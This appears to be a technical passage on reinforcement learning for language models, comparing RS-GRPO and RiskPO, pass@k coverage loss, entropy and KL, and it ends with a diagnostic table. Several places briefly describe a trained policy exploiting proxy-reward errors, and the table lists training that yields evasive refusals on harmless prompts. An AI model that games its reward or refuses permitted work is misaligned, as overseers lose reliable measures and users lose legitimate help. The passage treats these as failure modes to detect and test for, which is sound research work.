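A more useful measure is the number of different methods among correct solutions. A person or another language model can sort the solutions by method. The effective number of methods is $1/\sum_m q_m^2$, where $q_m$ is the share of correct solutions that use method $m$. If 13 of 16 correct solutions use algebra, two use geometry and one uses induction, the effective number is 1.5, although three methods appear. The result depends on how finely the judge separates methods, so the same judge should label every model's solutions, without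 knowing which model wrote them.

### The independent judge and equal KL

Errors in the proxy reward affect every reward quantile. An independent judge should therefore score a random sample of outputs and the 1% with the highest proxy rewards, because risk-seeking training depends most on those top outputs. If the judge rates them no higher than outputs at the 90th percentile, the extra proxy reward is probably error. A judge trained on the same preferences may share the proxy's bias toward lists or length, so people should do some of the scoring.

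These comparisons should use equal KL, for the reasons given in the section on testing a transform. But KL can be small even when training removes rare solutions. Suppose the base policy solves a problem 1% of the time, and training removes those solutions. The KL divergence can be as small as 0.01, while pass@256 on that problem falls from 92% to zero.

The forward KL, which averages over the base policy's outputs, would be infinite in this case. A related check that takes little compute is to save the base policy's rare correct solutions and compute their log-probabilities under the trained policy. A sharp fall means that the model has lost solutions it could produce before training.

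### Evidence that training narrows outputs

Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that reinforcement learning from human preferences made outputs less varied than supervised fine-tuning did, although it helped models generalize to new kinds of prompt. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem with verifier rewards by comparing trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k=128$.

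In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 gradually fell. Success rates on individual problems show how both can happen. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model had success rates near 100% on more Minerva problems and low rates on fewer, but there were also more problems it never solved.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems each model solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess rarely passes a full set of unit tests.

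The number of attempts at which the base model catches up varies widely. Jiang and colleagues trained several models with GRPO on the same 12,000 mathematics problems. These are averages over six benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | pass@1, base | pass@1, GRPO | pass@32, base | pass@32, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 | 23.7 | 28.7 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 | 27.7 | 38.4 | 48.1 |
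| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.4 | 20.2 | 34.4 | 33.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.9 | 11.8 | 27.9 | 21.0 |

At 32 attempts, Llama had lost coverage, while the top two models still had large gains. Beyond about 256 attempts, even those two fell below their base models, a decline that a developer who tested only up to $k=32$ would have missed.

### Why coverage falls

The loss in pass@k must come from how real training differs from the exact optimum under a KL penalty. With 0/1 rewards, that optimum raises the odds of every correct answer relative to every wrong one, so it lowers neither a prompt's success rate nor its pass@k at any $k$. In real training, a problem with a 1% success rate produces no correct answer in 92% of groups of eight samples, so it usually provides no signal. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the parameters they all share.

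Yue and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This improved pass@k slightly but left it below the base model's, so low entropy is only part of the cause. Drawing 32 responses per prompt instead of eight also helped slightly. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. The 1% example shows why the penalty might not help, but it isn't clear why it lowered pass@128.

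Their stronger claim is that current training adds no new reasoning patterns. Part of the evidence is that the trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, but this test covered only two AIME problems. Perplexity is also an average per token, so a 1% rise makes a 2,000-token solution over 400 million times less likely. A solution can therefore have low perplexity under the base model even if the base model would almost never generate it.

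Zero successes in a finite sample don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. After 1,024 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. There is good evidence that coverage falls at practical values of $k$, but not that reinforcement learning is permanently limited.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts prompts by how well the base model solves them. It attributes the loss to boundary prompts, which the base model rarely solves in one attempt but can solve in many. Its remedy aims to preserve those solutions, not to discover new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. Takashiro and colleagues cite evidence that earlier training also matters, since reinforcement learning with verifier rewards has worked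 less well on Llama models than on Qwen models.

*RiskPO* also claims to expand what the base model can do, because its method solved problems that GRPO missed in 16 attempts. That comparison is with GRPO, so showing expansion beyond the base model would require giving the base model hundreds of attempts at the same problems.

### Why RS-GRPO and RiskPO use opposite labels

The RS-GRPO paper calls its method risk seeking, the RiskPO paper calls its method risk averse, and both report better exploration. The labels refer to different lotteries, since RS-GRPO's is over the answers to one question and RiskPO's is over total scores on five random questions. With 0/1 rewards, RS-GRPO is also risk averse across questions, so both methods are meant to give hard questions more influence.

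The methods take different approaches to this goal. The table compares a question the policy solves 10% of the time with one it solves 90% of the time. The RiskPO comparison uses the earlier quantiles of 1 and 4 and assumes that the policy solves each of the other four questions half the time.

| Quantity | 10% question | 90% question |
|---|---|---|
| RS-GRPO (β = 2), correct minus wrong advantage | 1.95 | 0.47 |
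| RS-GRPO (β = 2), average advantage | 0 | 0 |
| RiskPO, correct minus wrong advantage | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| RiskPO, average advantage | −1.93 | −1.16 |

Both RS-GRPO and RiskPO use larger advantages on the hard question. In RS-GRPO, the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers is also larger on that question. In RiskPO, the gap is the same for both questions, and only the average advantage differs. That difference can matter when a trainer takes several steps on the same batch, because negative advantages then keep lowering the probability of the sampled answers, which shifts probability to answers the policy didn't sample. This could help exploration without improving the average direction of the update.

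### When reinforcement raises entropy

*RiskPO* gives a useful formula for the change in entropy after a small natural-gradient step of size $\eta$ on one prompt:

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(y),\,A(y)\big),$$

where $A(y)$ is the advantage. Reinforcing answers that are already likely lowers entropy, and reinforcing rare ones raises it.

Suppose each prompt has two possible answers, one of them correct. With prompt weight $w$, the formula becomes

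$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,w\,p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With equal weights, entropy rises by $0.20\eta$ on a prompt at $p=0.1$ and falls by the same amount on a prompt at $p=0.9$. With RS-GRPO at $\beta=2$, it rises by $0.39\eta$ on the hard prompt and falls by only $0.09\eta$ on the easy one. Risk seeking over answers can therefore preserve entropy by moving weight to hard prompts, but entropy will still fall if nearly all the prompts are easy.

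*RiskPO* uses the general formula to argue that risk-averse training keeps entropy higher. The proof needs an assumption about how an output's probability varies with its reward. The supporting measurements show that the model was most confident on the easiest and hardest questions, but the entropy formula concerns different answers to the same question. With 0/1 rewards, RiskPO's average advantage on one question takes only two values, so the risk attitude can change the size of the covariance but not its sign.

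In the experiments, entropy stayed higher under RiskPO than under GRPO, and it fell sharply when the objective favoured the best bundles instead. The size, noise and offset of the advantages are more likely causes than risk aversion, as they are for the accuracy gap between RiskPO and the version that favours the best bundles.

### Optimistic and pessimistic weights

Older control experiments showed a similar pattern. Markowitz and colleagues trained simulated robots in six tasks, with five random seeds each, and weighted whole episodes by the rank of their reward. Their pessimistic setting gives an episode at the 10th percentile a weight of about 1.67, compared with 0.46 for one at the 90th. The optimistic setting swaps these weights. Pessimistic weighting produced higher policy variance, which usually meant higher entropy. They argue that optimistic weighting does the opposite, making entropy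 fall faster.

Their explanation also depends on the sign of the advantages. Suppose the episodes at the 10th and 90th percentiles have advantages of −1 and 1. Pessimistic weighting changes these to −1.67 and 0.46, so training mostly makes the policy less likely to repeat its worse episodes. Optimistic weighting changes them to −0.46 and 1.67, so training mostly makes the policy more likely to repeat its better ones.

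Results from language models are mixed. Jiang and colleagues saw entropy collapse quickly when they trained with Walder and Karkhanis's method, which they attributed to its lack of negative advantages. But Walder and Karkhanis found that entropy rose with $k$. A simple test would be to subtract the mean advantage after weighting and train again. If the entropy difference disappears, the nonzero mean caused it.

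Higher entropy also doesn't guarantee better exploration. In the robot tasks, another algorithm, FOCOPS, had consistently higher entropy than the pessimistic method but earned less reward. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, Walder and Karkhanis added an entropy bonus to PPO and kept the best of several coefficients. With the bonus, Gemma2-9B reached a pass@16 of only 8.9%, about the same as with ordinary training and far below the result of training for pass@8.

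### When risk seeking produces variety

A small example by Walder and Karkhanis shows that a policy can take more risk without producing more diverse samples. The policy picks a number from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation of 0.1, and training can change only the mean. The reward is the number squared if it is between 0 and 1, and zero otherwise. If training maximizes the expected reward of a single attempt, the best mean is about 0.86, and 8% of samples exceed 1 and get zero reward. If it maximizes the expected reward of the best of eight attempts, the best mean is about 0.97, and more than a third of samples exceed 1.

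Risk seeking increases variety when the best answers are less likely under the policy than its usual ones, because training moves probability towards rare answers. Once the best answers become common, further training can concentrate the policy on them. Pass@k slows this concentration, but selecting the top fraction of every batch doesn't.

Variety lasts only if there is another reason for it, for example that the model can't tell which of two strategies a problem requires and the system will make several attempts. The samples must also contain some successes, and what the model learns from hard problems must not make it worse at others. If the reward is unreliable, the extra variety may consist of new ways to exploit the reward.

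### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Likely causes | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| More evasive answers | A concave transform or a pessimistic reward favours the predictable score of a refusal, or refusals score too well on helpfulness | Measure refusals on harmless prompts at equal KL, and check the helpfulness scores that refusals receive |
| Lower pass@1 | Training on hard prompts interferes with easy ones, or pass@k training stops early on easy prompts | Track prompts that were easy at the start: falling success suggests interference, while small gains suggest early stopping |
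| Proxy reward rises but the judge's score doesn't | The policy exploits reward errors, and a convex transform may magnify them | Plot both scores against KL, then have people review the top 1% by proxy reward |
| Fewer correct methods, or pass@k below the base at large k | Training concentrates on common solutions, or rare successes provide too little signal | Match the base model's entropy by raising the temperature: if pass@k stays low, check the log-probabilities of the base model's rare correct solutions |
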